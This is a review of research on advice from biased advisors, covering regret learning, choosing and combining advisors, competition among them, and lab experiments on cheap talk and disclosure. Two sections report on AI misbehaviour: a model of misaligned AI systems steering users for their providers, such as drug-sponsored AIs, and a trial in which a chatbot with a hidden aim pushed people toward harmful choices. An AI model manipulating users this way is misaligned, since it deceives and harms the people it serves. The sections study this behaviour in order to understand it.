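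The usual standard for such algorithms is regret, which is what the learner would have earned from the best single choice in hindsight minus what she actually earned. An algorithm has no regret if its regret per round approaches zero. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a player who faces such a learner repeatedly. Under mild assumptions, he can get about as much as he would by publicly committing to a fixed strategy. He can't get more than this if the learner has only two actions, but he sometimes can if she has three or more and mostly chooses whichever has the best average record.

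For example, suppose a saver holds one of three funds each month, and the seller who runs them chooses whether the month is calm or wild. In a calm month, fund A gains 1p and B loses £1. In a wild month, A loses £1 and B gains £1. C always breaks even. The seller earns £2 if the saver holds C in a wild month, but loses £2 if she holds C in a calm month or B in any month. He earns nothing if she holds A. With any fixed mix of calm and wild months, he can't earn more than zero on average, because she would choose B if most months were wild.

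Suppose he makes the first 50 months calm and the next 50 wild. The saver holds A until its record turns negative in month 51, then switches to C. Fund B gains £1 every month from then on, but its total stays below C's until the end because it lost £50 earlier. She holds C for 49 months, and the seller earns £98.

By the usual standard, the saver's regret is only 50p, because she lost 50p in total and the best single fund would have broken even. But she would have earned £49 more if she had held B in the months when she held C. Swap regret counts this mistake because it measures how much she could have gained by replacing each fund with another in every month she held it. Deng and colleagues prove that the other player can't steer a learner in this way if her average swap regret also approaches zero. In the long run, he gets no more than he could by committing.

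Lin and Chen's *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* extends these results to Bayesian persuasion and contracts, where the learner keeps a separate record for each message. If her average regret is r, an advisor who can't commit to a strategy can get within roughly √r of the payoff he would get if he could. If her average swap regret is s, he can't exceed that payoff by more than roughly s. With a swap regret of 0.01 per round, he gains little from changing his behaviour over time. But this limits only what he gains by steering her, so a learner with no swap regret can still gain nothing from his advice, just as the judge gains nothing when the prosecutor commits to the investigation that is best for him.

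## What models say about choosing and combining advisors

A learner who can choose her advisors sometimes does better with one whose goal isn't the closest to hers. An advisor's known bias can make his warnings more informative, and disagreeing with her can make him search harder for evidence. A second advisor helps most when the two are biased in different directions. Under some conditions, several badly misaligned advisors leave the learner as well off as a perfectly aligned one would, but competition among them doesn't remove a bias they all share.

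### Is the closest advisor the best?

In the standard example, a learner choosing between equally informed advisors should pick the one with the smaller bias. But a better-informed advisor can be the better choice even with a larger bias. For example, under cheap talk, a fully informed advisor with a bias of 0.1 leaves her with an expected squared error of 0.031. An unbiased advisor whose signal equals the state 80% of the time, and is otherwise a random draw, leaves her with about the same error, 0.030.

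*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) considers a leader who can consult two advisors, one who is politically close to her and another who is better informed but more biased. As the informed advisor's bias grows, the leader may first drop the close advisor to keep the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, she replaces the informed advisor.

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, argued that a rational learner may do best to seek advice biased toward the choice she already favors. Suppose a saver is considering 1,000 funds, 800 of them good. She gains 1 from each good fund she buys and loses 1 from each bad one, so buying them all gains her 600. Her possible advisors all see the same score s for each fund, distributed like the loan officer's scores (with density 2s for good funds and 2(1 − s) for bad ones). They differ only in how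 low a score must be before they warn her against a fund.

| Warns if the score is below | Good funds warned against | Bad funds warned against | Chance that a warning is right | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (neutral) | 200 | 150 | 43% | 600 |
| 0.2 (leans towards buying) | 32 | 72 | 69% | 640 |
| 0.1 (leans further) | 8 | 38 | 83% | 630 |

The neutral advisor's warnings are wrong more often than right, so the investor buys the funds anyway and gains nothing from his advice. An advisor who likes almost every fund rarely warns her, but those warnings change her mind. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies this argument to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased advisor can alert a leader to a proposal's dangers.

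The example gives a better reason to avoid a neutral advisor than to choose a misaligned one. The saver would choose a cutoff of 0.2 if she saw the scores herself, so the most useful advisor is still the one whose recommendations match her own goals and beliefs.

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) gives a stronger reason to choose an advisor who disagrees. In its model, the advisor and the learner have the same payoff function but different opinions about the likely state. The advisor decides how hard to look for evidence, and he can hide what he finds but not falsify it.

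Suppose a decision-maker expects the state to be 0, her advisor expects it to be 1, and each attaches a variance of 1 to their estimate. Evidence with a noise variance of 1 would move each estimate halfway to the observed value. If she acts without evidence, the advisor expects a squared error of 2, half from uncertainty and half from what he sees as her mistaken opinion. If she sees the evidence, he expects an error of 0.75, with 0.5 from the remaining uncertainty and 0.25 because their estimates still differ by ½. He therefore gains 1.25 from showing her evidence, while an advisor who shared her opinion would gain 0.5. If the effort of searching rises with the square of the chance of success, the advisor who disagrees with her is 2.5 times as likely to find evidence as the one who agrees.

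The drawback of an advisor with a different opinion is that he hides some of the evidence that contradicts him. When he reports nothing, the learner suspects this and moves away from his opinion, which gives him a further reason to search for evidence. Che and Kartik prove that if the difference of opinion is small enough, she gains more from his extra effort than she loses from the hidden evidence.

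A difference in goals doesn't have the same effect. An advisor who wants the action to be b above the state loses an extra b² whether or not the learner sees the evidence, so he has no extra reason to find it if she would see it anyway. If he can hide it, her suspicion still motivates him to find it. But in Che and Kartik's numerical example, her payoff at first falls as his bias moves away from zero, and it rises above what she would get from an unbiased advisor only once the bias is large.

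The benefit of a difference of opinion also depends on who decides. If the dissenter can choose the action himself, he has nobody to persuade, and his gain from finding evidence falls from 1.25 to 0.5. Dessein's case for delegation assumes the advisor is already informed, so it is weaker when the advisor has to find the information.

### Two advisors and one question

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, study a learner who consults two fully informed advisors in turn, with the second hearing what the first says. They found that consulting both always helps if the advisors are biased in opposite directions. If both are biased in the same direction, the learner does no better than with the less biased one alone, because the second advisor has no reason to correct an exaggeration that he welcomes. With biases of 0.1 and 0.2 in the standard example, her loss is therefore at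 best 0.0308, the same as with only the advisor whose bias is 0.1.

Suppose a saver has a bullish advisor, who wants her to invest 10 percentage points more than the right share, and a bearish one, who wants her to invest 10 points less. In one equilibrium, the bullish advisor speaks first, and each says "low" or "high". She invests 10% if the bullish advisor says "low", 90% if both say "high", and 50% if the bullish advisor says "high" and the bearish one says "low". The bullish advisor says "low" when the right share is below 20%, and the bearish one says "high" when it is above 80%. When the right share is exactly 20%, the bullish advisor wants her to invest 30%, which is halfway between the 10% she would invest if he said "low" and the 50% she would invest if he said "high".

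With both advisors, the learner's loss is 0.0193, over a third less than with either one alone. As in Calvert's argument, she learns most when one of them speaks against his own leaning. Krishna and Morgan show that no equilibrium of this exchange reveals everything, but full revelation can become possible if the advisors are allowed to reply to each other.

These results depend on the advisors taking turns. If two advisors report at the same time and both want a higher action than the learner does, the learner can act on the lower of their figures. Neither can then raise the action alone, so both may as well be honest. But if they observe the state with even slight errors, they no longer have reason to be honest, because each advisor's figure will sometimes be the lower one and he gains by raising it.

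Opposed advisors who report simultaneously can also reveal everything in theory, but only if the learner responds to a discrepancy by choosing an action outside the range of their reports. Suppose the bullish advisor says 0.6 and the bearish one says 0.5. If the truth is 0.5, the bullish advisor has lied, and any action between 0.5 and 0.7 would reward him. If the truth is 0.6, the bearish advisor has lied, and any action between 0.4 and 0.6 would reward him. To deter both lies, the learner must choose 0.4 or less, or 0.7 or more, even though both advisors place the state between 0.5 and 0.6. It is hard to see why she would believe such an action was best. If the advisors' observations were noisy, their reports would almost always differ, and she would have to take such an action nearly every time.

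### Two advisors and several questions

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that two advisors can reveal everything when the decision has several dimensions, however large their biases. The learner asks each advisor only about the direction in which that advisor has no stake.

Suppose a learner has to set spending on two projects. Advisor A wants to spend 0.3 more than she does on each, so he agrees with her about the difference between the two budgets. Advisor B wants to move 0.3 from the second project to the first, so he agrees with her about the total. If A reports that the first project should get 0.2 more than the second, and B reports that the total should be 1, she spends 0.6 on the first and 0.4 on the second. Neither advisor has a reason to lie, because A's report can't affect the total and B's can't affect the difference. This would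 still be true if their biases were 30 instead of 0.3. With squared losses, the learner can divide the questions in a similar way unless the two biases point along the same line.

The result can fail when the possible states are limited. If A reports a difference of 0.9 and B a total of 0.3, the second budget would have to be −0.3, which is impossible, so at least one advisor has lied. The learner again needs a response that deters both. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) showed that when the set of states is bounded, full revelation is impossible if the biases are large enough and point in sufficiently different directions.

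Noise can also give the advisors a reason to lie. Suppose A's report is imprecise and a large total usually means that the first project needs more. The learner will then use B's total to help estimate the difference, so B can shift money towards the first project by overstating the total.

### When competition brings out more evidence

Advisors with opposed interests can end up revealing the whole truth if they can commit to what evidence they will produce. In the prosecutor example, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting each defendant she convicts, so a defence lawyer who could order further tests would need only slight evidence of innocence to get an acquittal. The prosecutor would respond with more evidence against the guilty. Full revelation is the only outcome that neither side would want to change, and it reduces the judge's loss from 0.3 to zero.

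This assumes that either side can add any test it likes to what the other has produced. In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Gentzkow and Kamenica show that competition produces evidence no less informative than the advisors would choose together, whatever their preferences, if each advisor can raise the total evidence on his own to any more informative level the group could reach. If some advisor can't, there are preferences for which competition reveals less than collusion would. For example, a lawyer who can order only tests whose errors are independent of the prosecutor's may be unable to add exactly the evidence that the prosecutor left out.

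In a companion paper, Gentzkow and Kamenica found that when the available signals are rich enough, adding advisors never reduces the information revealed. According to *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020), Li and Norman (2018) showed that this result fails if any of its assumptions is dropped.

Gradwohl and colleagues also find that a learner may do better by listening to only one of the competing advisors. In their example, a policy is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and a policymaker gets 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. Suppose each of two experts has a 10% chance of sharing the policymaker's goal and otherwise wants the policy in any case. A single expert with no competitor then gives the policymaker an expected payoff of 0.55. Listening to both experts may raise that to only about 0.6, because both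 usually recommend the policy whether it is beneficial or harmful.

If the policymaker instead compares the rules the experts commit to and then consults only one of them, the payoff is 1 in every equilibrium. If the better rule still led to some mistakes, the other expert could copy it but correct those mistakes in the cases where he turns out to be unbiased. The policymaker would switch to him and both would gain, so the rule the policymaker chooses in equilibrium cannot lead to mistakes.

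The result holds for any positive chance that an expert is unbiased, but fails when that chance is zero. It therefore relies on a policymaker who notices even the smallest difference between two rules.

### Competition between misaligned AI systems

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who can consult several AI systems whose providers all want something different from her. Each provider commits to a way of conversing, much as a company does when it releases a model with fixed weights. No provider has to be close to the user. Instead, some weighted average of their payoff functions must be close to hers. If u is her payoff, U₁ to Uₖ are theirs, and the weights w₁ to wₖ are non-negative and add up to 1, then for some constant c,

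|w₁U₁(a, x) + … + wₖUₖ(a, x) + c − u(a, x)| ≤ ε

for every action a and state x.

The paper's example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose three companies each sell one drug, and each company's AI gets the doctor's payoff, plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes that company's drug. Whichever drug the doctor picks, exactly one AI gets the extra 0.3, so the AIs' average payoff is the doctor's payoff plus 0.1. The constant c cancels the 0.1, so ε is zero even though every AI is badly misaligned.

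In the standard example, the condition matches Krishna and Morgan's distinction between advisors with opposed biases and advisors biased in the same direction. The average of the losses (a − x − 0.1)² and (a − x + 0.1)² is (a − x)² + 0.01, which differs from the learner's loss only by a constant. Opposed biases of unequal size also cancel with the right weights. But if two advisors have biases of 0.1 and 0.2 in the same direction, any weighted average of their losses still has a bias of at least 0.1.

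Collina and colleagues prove three guarantees, which assume different things about the user:

- **She consults every AI and responds optimally.** If a single aligned AI could lead her to the best action given everything that she and the AI know, she loses at most 2ε in any equilibrium.
- **She reports her honest estimates and sometimes picks a slightly worse action.** Her loss is then at most 2ε plus terms for estimation errors and imperfect choices. This requires her information and the AI's to be substitutes, meaning roughly that each is worth less to someone who has the other.
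- **She evaluates the AIs and then uses only the best one.** She gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned AI could give her under the same limits on conversation. This needs no assumption about how information is distributed.

The 2ε limit is the same as for a single committed advisor, but here only the weighted average of the providers' payoffs has to be close to the user's. Suppose ε is zero and an equilibrium leaves the doctor 0.1 worse off than an aligned AI would. If one AI switched to the aligned AI's behaviour, the doctor's payoff would rise by 0.1. The companies' weighted average payoff would rise by the same amount, so at least one company would gain. That company would have a reason to switch, so the original situation can't be an equilibrium.

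The guarantee for the imperfect user is mainly of theoretical interest. According to the formulas in the proof, she would need about 600 trillion rounds of conversation to keep the error in her estimates below 0.1 with 99% reliability, even with only two possible actions. Real conversations may converge much faster, but the theorem doesn't show that they do. Choosing the best AI after a trial is more realistic, though the user still has to judge correctly how well each one would serve her.

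### Tests of the averaging condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether weighted averages of AI systems' judgments come closer to a person's than any single system's do. They used an AI model with a prompt about everyday common sense as the "human", and created the misaligned AIs with 100 rewordings of that prompt. On 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, the best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single AI's.

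One experiment compared 100 AI raters with the average ratings of real viewers on MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings. The best weighted average of the AI raters reduced the error by about 71%, or 75% if the weights didn't have to add up to 1. A simple average did worse than the best single rater, so the weights matter. But the user doesn't need to know them, because the guarantees require only that suitable weights exist.

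They also compared individual Americans' answers to opinion polls with those of nine language models. Across the four survey panels shown, with 50 respondents sampled from each, the best combination with non-negative weights consistently fitted people's answers better than the best single model.

These experiments test the condition but not competition itself, since the AIs weren't trying to influence anyone. They also measure average errors, while ε is the largest error over all actions and states, so a 52% reduction in mean squared error doesn't give a limit on the user's loss.

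Collina and colleagues separately simulated competition in small games with up to six AIs. In the worst equilibrium, the user's payoff sometimes equalled the guaranteed level but never fell below it. Adding a second AI usually raised the payoff significantly. According to *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, competition reliably helped when the condition approximately held, but did not always help when the condition failed.

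### What breaks the guarantee

The doctor in the drug example may also want the option of prescribing nothing. The three AIs' average payoff then includes an extra 0.1 for each drug but no extra for prescribing nothing. Choosing the constant c to split this difference evenly makes ε 0.05, so the doctor could lose up to 0.1. With 30 companies, each making one drug, the limit on the doctor's loss would fall to 0.01.

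Adding more companies wouldn't help if every AI added 0.3 for any drug, whoever made it. The average would still favour treatment by 0.3, and the limit on the doctor's loss would stay at 0.3. If a patient would be better off by 0.2 without treatment, no AI would gain by making that clear.

Shared biases also weaken one argument for expecting the condition to hold. Collina and colleagues show that if developers all aim at the user's goal and miss it in independent, random ways, the errors average out. With ten actions and ten states, their formula requires about 1,660 models to be 95% sure that ε is at most 0.05. Few markets have that many independent developers, and models trained on similar data or by similar methods may well make the same mistakes. The condition is more plausible where providers' interests are directly opposed, as with the drug companies.

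The providers also have to respond to each other. In another example, a judge's payoff is exactly the sum of a prosecutor's and a defence lawyer's, so the condition holds with ε = 0 once the payoffs are rescaled. If each advisor acts as though the other didn't exist, the judge gets 5/3, the same as she would get by convicting everyone without any advice. With full knowledge she would get 2.

The guarantees assume that providers can't change an AI's behaviour after the user has assessed it. Collina and colleagues note that cheap talk may become the better model as AI systems adapt more over time.

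### Many users with different goals

A provider that serves many users may want some of them to be well informed and others not. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares providers that can treat each user differently with providers that must offer everyone the same model.

Suppose two users each have to pick the correct option from 20 equally likely ones. Each gets 1 for picking correctly and 0.1 for not picking at all. Provider A gets 1/3 if the first user picks correctly and 2/3 if the second doesn't pick. Provider B has the same payoffs with the users swapped. If each provider must offer the same model to both users, it would gain 1/3 and lose 2/3 by revealing the answer. So there is an equilibrium in which neither provider reveals anything and each user gets 0.1.

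With personalised models, A can tell only the first user the answer, and B can tell only the second. Both users then get 1, while each provider's payoff falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Collina and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which holds if each provider's payoff is approximately a sum of parts, one per user, and each user's payoff is close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern her. Every user then does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI that knows only what the relevant providers all know. Without competition, personalisation can hurt users, because a single provider can use it to exploit each of them separately.

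A stronger condition protects users even when everyone gets the same model. Each relevant provider's payoff must be close to a weighted combination of the users' payoffs, and the provider must be able to reveal everything it knows. Adding one user can still break this guarantee. In one example, a provider tells its only user the truth, and her payoff is 1. Then a second user arrives whom the provider prefers to keep uninformed, so it tells neither user anything, and the first user's payoff falls to ⅔. With personalised models, the original users keep their guarantee when a new user arrives.

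Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on the opinion polls, with demographic groups as the users. The fitting error was about 30–40% larger for the stronger condition. The limit on a user's loss also depends on how much weight some provider gives to her group. When they grouped people by political ideology and used a single model, the limit for the worst-served group was at least 14 times the fitting error with the best model and more than 20,000 times with the worst. Adding one or two more models reduced these multiples by orders of magnitude. Some groups were still harder to match than others, and very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest of the ideological groups.

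## What laboratory experiments find

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the gap between the advisor's goal and the learner's, and can measure directly how much it reduces the learner's earnings. In experiments on cheap talk, the learner's loss grows with the gap, roughly as the most informative equilibrium predicts, although people don't play that equilibrium. Advisors reveal more than the theory predicts and learners trust them more, but learners misread so much of what they hear that they usually earn slightly less than predicted.

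### The loss at each bias

Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995) ran the first direct test in *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*. Both the state and the action were whole numbers from 1 to 4, and the experimenters varied how far the two players' preferences diverged. As the preferences moved apart, messages became less informative and actions matched the state less often. The decline in matching was weak between neighbouring levels of divergence and clearer between levels further apart.

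With only four states, this design couldn't distinguish sharply between the theories. A learner who gets no information is indifferent between 2 and 3. If she breaks the tie by copying the advisor's number, half the time she behaves exactly like someone who believes him.

Cai and Wang avoided this problem in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003) by using five states (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9) and nine actions (1 to 9). The learner earned 110 points for matching the state, about 84 if she missed by 2 and about 40 if she missed by 4. The advisor's payoff had the same form but peaked at the state plus a bias that both players knew. The main sessions had 28 to 32 players each, mostly UCLA undergraduates. No two players met more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

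In *Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer, 2009), 60 Caltech students played 45 rounds with states and actions from 1 to 5. The researchers also tracked some of the advisors' eye movements. The table gives the learners' average payoffs in both experiments. The predictions come from the most informative equilibrium, and the loss is 110 minus the payoff.

| Experiment | Bias | Predicted payoff | Actual payoff | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
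|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and Wang | 0.5 | 110.0 | 101.8 | 0 | 8.2 |
| | 1.2 | 95.4 | 93.5 | 14.6 | 16.5 |
| | 2 | 87.4 | 83.7 | 22.6 | 26.3 |
| | 4 | 71.6 | 65.8 | 38.4 | 44.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0 | 110.0 | 101.3 | 0 | 8.7 |
| | 1 | 91.4 | 86.9 | 18.6 | 23.1 |
| | 2 | 80.8 | 80.6 | 29.2 | 29.5 |

In both experiments, learners lost 8 or 9 points even when the advisor had no reason to mislead them. At a bias of 0.5 he has no reason to lie, because the states are 2 apart and even the smallest lie would overshoot his goal. Part of the loss therefore comes from error. The gap itself adds slightly less to the loss than the theory predicts. In Cai and Wang's experiment, raising the bias from 0.5 to 4 increased the loss by 36 points, while the theory predicts an increase of 38.4.

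The theory also predicts a maximum loss. Once the bias exceeds 2.5 in Cai and Wang's game, the advisor's messages should carry no information, and a learner who ignores them and always chooses 5 loses 38.4 points on average. With a bias of 4, the students lost 44.2, so they would have done better without an advisor.

The average payoffs were close to the predictions in points, as Cai and Wang stress. But all of the advisor's knowledge was worth only 38.4 points to the learner, so a small difference in points can be a large share of what the learner could gain. The students gained 79% of the 38.4 points at the smallest bias, 57% and 32% at the next two, and lost the equivalent of 15% at the largest.

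### More information without a smaller loss

Cai and Wang's advisors were far more honest than the theory predicts. With a bias of 4, the correlation between state and message should have been zero, but it was 0.39. The learners also trusted the messages too much, with a correlation of 0.54 between message and action. Yet the correlation between state and action was only 0.21. At biases of 1.2 and 2, the correlation between state and action was slightly lower than predicted, even though the advisors were more open and the learners more trusting than the theory predicts.

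Learners wasted much of the information by misreading it. When the bias was 4, advisors who said "5" had most often seen a 1, and the states they had seen averaged 3.25. A learner who knew this would have chosen 3 and lost about 30 points on average. A learner who took the message at face value would have chosen 5 and lost about 40, the same as if she had ignored the message.

A learner couldn't know which kind of advisor she had. Some advisors told the truth, while others added the bias to the state and named the action they wanted. Some learners believed what they heard, and others subtracted the bias. Suppose the bias was 4, the state was 3 and the advisor said "7". A learner who subtracted 4 got it right, and one who believed him missed by 4. If an honest advisor said "7", the first learner missed by 4 and the second was right. Good and bad matches partly cancelled out. Cai and Wang use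 this to explain why average payoffs were so close to those of an equilibrium that the group as a whole wasn't playing.

According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, 25 years of evidence from other experiments also supports the prediction that less information gets through as preferences diverge. It offers little or no support for the prediction that advisors group states into intervals. Instead, advisors tend to add some amount to the true number, which lets an attentive learner infer more than she could in equilibrium.

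Players' behaviour changes little with practice within a session. Cai and Wang found no clear learning over 31 rounds, and Wang and colleagues found only a slight drift towards equilibrium. When Wang and colleagues kept the same two students paired throughout, the advisors were more honest. At a bias of 2, the correlation between state and message was about 0.5, compared with 0.34 when partners changed.

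### Why advisors reveal more than predicted

One explanation is that people reason only a step or two ahead, so the escalating exaggeration that in theory prevents exact honesty stops early. In this account, called level-k reasoning, the simplest advisor tells the truth and the simplest learner believes him. An advisor one step up expects to be believed, so he adds the bias to his report, and a learner one step up expects this and subtracts it. Cai and Wang could classify about 75% of their subjects this way.

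Quantal response equilibrium, a different model, also fits their data well. In this model, people predict each other correctly but make mistakes, and they make a mistake less often the more it would lower their payoff. Choices alone therefore don't show how people were thinking, so Wang and colleagues also recorded where advisors looked.

Of the 17 advisors in the main design, classified by the messages they sent, only one was a simple truth-teller. Four reasoned one step ahead and three reasoned two steps. Four sent the messages that were best given what learners actually did, four played the equilibrium, and one fitted no type. Eye movements mostly agreed with this classification. Advisors who seemed to reason one step ahead looked mainly at the payoffs from the action that matched the state and from the action they wanted the learner to take.

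Advisors spent about five times as long looking at the payoffs for the true state as at those for any other state. Wang and colleagues conclude that the advisors couldn't fully think like someone who doesn't know the state, which an equilibrium strategy requires.

The experiment also suggests that better information about her advisor could reduce the learner's loss. A statistical model that used an advisor's message and eye movements predicted the state much better than the learners did. At a bias of 2, learners who acted on its predictions would have earned about 98 points instead of 81, which removes about 60% of their loss. But the advisors didn't know anyone would use their eye movements this way, and they could have looked elsewhere if they had.

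Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated this experiment with Taiwanese subjects and found similar excess honesty. When the same people played a simpler version with three states, the results came closer to equilibrium, as one would expect if people depart from equilibrium because the reasoning is difficult.

Another explanation is that people dislike lying, or dislike what lies do to others. The advisors' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, which could reflect guilt or mental effort. Wang and colleagues think effort is more likely. At a bias of 2, advisors who looked more at the learner's payoffs misstated the state by 0.88 on average, compared with 0.71 for those who looked less. If guilt limited lying, the first group should have lied less. With so few advisors, this difference is only suggestive.

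*Do Liars Believe?* finds that concern for other people's payoffs can explain why some advisors are honest. It also finds that people who lie as advisors still believe messages when they play the learner, so learners don't simply assume that others behave as they do. But in *Strategic information transmission and social preferences*, Cabrales, Feri and colleagues report that advisors also deceive learners when their interests don't conflict, which a general taste for honesty can't explain.

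Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested whether aversion to lying predicted honest advice. They measured this aversion in a separate game, where an advisor saw a number from 1 to 6 and earned more for reporting a higher number. About a third of 233 advisors always told the truth in that game, but in the main experiment, fewer than 7% of advisors' messages were honest when interests conflicted. An advisor's tendency to lie in one game was almost uncorrelated (0.10) with his tendency to lie in the other.

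The form of the advice mattered more. At the middle level of conflict, advisors who could make only factual statements told the truth against their own interest 16% of the time. Advisors who could only recommend a project did so 2.5% of the time. People apparently find it easier to give a self-serving recommendation than to state a falsehood, so a learner may get more out of asking for facts. (The difference was smaller, and not statistically significant, when conflict was more common.)

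A few learners with limited reasoning can also make selfish advisors more honest. If some learners take messages literally, an advisor has a reason to speak plainly whenever his interests match theirs, and this keeps the language meaningful for everyone else. In a survey of cheap talk experiments, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) suggest that credulity may come from ordinary life, where it usually makes sense to take people at their word.

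### Keeping the decision or handing it over

In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's main experiment, which compares talk with delegation, 466 participants at the University of Amsterdam played managers (learners) and workers (advisors). The manager had to choose project A, B or C, and only the worker knew which of four states had occurred. In three states, the manager and worker wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager's payoffs from A, B and C were 120, 80 and 10, and the worker's were 10, 80 and 120. The experimenters varied the gap by changing how often the fourth state occurred.

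The table shows how many points per round the manager gained over always choosing A, her best choice without advice. Under delegation, she could rule out some projects in advance, and the prediction assumes she did so optimally. For talk, the theory allows two equilibria at the lower levels of conflict, so the table gives a range.

| Chance of conflict | Gain from full knowledge | Talk, predicted | Talk, actual | Delegation, predicted | Delegation, actual |
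|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50.0 | 17.5–24.1 | 23.0 | 22.5 | 21.2 |
| 40% | 40.0 | 6.0–11.3 | 9.6 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| 60% | 26.7 | 0 | −3.5 | 0 | −9.5 |

Talk did about as well as the theory allows when conflict was rare or moderate. When conflict was common, managers would again have done better without an advisor. They still followed many messages favouring B or C, even though A was usually the better choice.

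At the highest level of conflict, delegation did worse than predicted because managers gave workers too much freedom. The best rule allowed only project A, but managers limited the worker to one project only 42% of the time. They allowed two projects 45% of the time and all three 13% of the time. Allowing more than one project accounts for almost all of the 9.5 points lost. Managers did adjust in the right direction, allowing 2.6 projects on average when conflict was rare and 1.7 when it was common.

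When managers could choose between communication and delegation, they kept the decision in 63% to 71% of rounds. In some later rounds, where they had to delegate fully or not at all, they kept it at least 85% of the time. Keeping it was sensible at the middle level of conflict, where they earned nearly 9 points more with communication than with delegation.

This doesn't contradict the models in which delegation is far better than talk, because those models assume an advisor who always wants slightly too much. In this experiment, a worker wanted either exactly what the manager wanted or the opposite. When he wanted the opposite and could choose freely, he chose the manager's worst project at least three-quarters of the time.

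Lai and Lim ran an earlier test, *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, in 2012. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof describe its two games, one in which the manager should keep the decision and one in which she should delegate it. Managers' choices largely followed the theory, but many refused to delegate in the second game. Lai and Lim think these managers refused because they expected workers to reveal useful information. Other experiments suggest that such managers are right to expect this, but may overestimate how much they will gain from the information.

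The stakes in all of these experiments were small. In Amsterdam, 250 points were worth one euro, so full knowledge was worth at most 20 cents a round. At Caltech, students earned $12 to $27 on top of a show-up fee. Larger sums might make learners more careful, but they would also make lying more profitable, and these designs can't show which effect would be larger. The UCLA and Caltech players were students, not professional advisors. Wang and colleagues point out that experience and self-selection may matter a great deal in fields such as politics and used-car sales.

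### When the advisor can commit

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) varied the advisor's power to commit. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The learner earned money for guessing the colour correctly, and the advisor earned money whenever she guessed red. Before seeing the ball, he chose a plan for what to say about each colour. The plan was binding with a known probability. Otherwise, he could change his message after seeing the ball.

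This is the prosecutor's problem with a prior of one third. An advisor who must always follow his plan should say "red" for every red ball and for half of the blue ones, which leaves the learner no better off than without advice. If he can't commit at all, she should learn nothing.

In other treatments, the advisor could stay silent but couldn't lie, and commitment should have the opposite effect. Without it, an advisor with a red ball would always show it, so silence would reveal a blue one. With full commitment, he can plan to stay silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones, which produces the prosecutor's result again.

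As predicted, more commitment led to more information when advisors could lie and to less when they could only hide information. Advisors also supplied more information when the learner needed stronger evidence before she would guess red, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's model predicts.

The amount of information advisors revealed matched the theory less well. Some advisors acted as though their plans didn't bind them, so they revealed too much when they couldn't lie and too little when they could. When advisors are fully committed to their plans, a rule against lying should make no difference to what the learner finds out, but learners in the experiment found out more when the rule applied. Such a rule may therefore protect learners even where it is redundant in theory.

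### Telling the learner about the conflict

In the experiments described so far, learners knew exactly what their advisors stood to gain, but few savers know this about their own advisors. Disclosure experiments compare learners who know about a conflict of interest with learners who don't.

The best-known experiment is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Learners estimated the value of the coins in a jar they saw briefly and from a distance, while their advisors could examine it up close. Some advisors earned more when the learner's estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Among learners whose advisors earned more for high estimates, one group knew about this conflict of interest and another didn't.

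Advisors who earned more for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Conflicted advisors suggested about $20 if the conflict was secret and about $24 if the learner knew about it. Learners who knew discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3, but the advice was exaggerated by an extra $4, so their estimates were higher and they earned less than learners who knew nothing about the conflict.

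Cain and colleagues suggest that advisors exaggerated more partly to offset the discount they expected learners to apply, and partly because the warning made exaggeration feel fair. The first reason also drives escalation in cheap-talk models, where learners in equilibrium anticipate the escalation and correct for all of it. The learners in this experiment corrected for most of it, but not all.

Later experiments give mixed results on how general the harm is. The title of Ismayilov and Potters's 2013 paper states its finding: *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, from the same year, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure can make people trust advice less yet follow it more. They attribute this to social pressure, since rejecting the advice after a disclosure can look like an accusation. The pressure eased when people could decide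 in private or change their minds later. So the effect of disclosure seems to depend heavily on the setting, and a learner who hears about a conflict face to face may need time alone before she decides.

### Chatbots with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed decisions with a chatbot. One version of the chatbot aimed only to help. Another secretly aimed to steer people towards options that were worse for them, and a third had the same hidden aim plus a set of psychological tactics. The decisions were either financial, such as which product to buy, or emotional, such as how to handle a conflict.

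On the financial decisions, 36% of people shifted towards a harmful option after talking to the neutral chatbot, compared with 62% for the chatbot with a hidden aim and 60% for the one with both a hidden aim and tactics. On the emotional decisions, the shares were 13%, 42% and 42%. The hidden aim therefore added between 24 and 30 percentage points, and the tactics added nothing further. Because the neutral chatbot's users also often shifted towards harmful options, a trial without a comparison group would have greatly overstated the harm.

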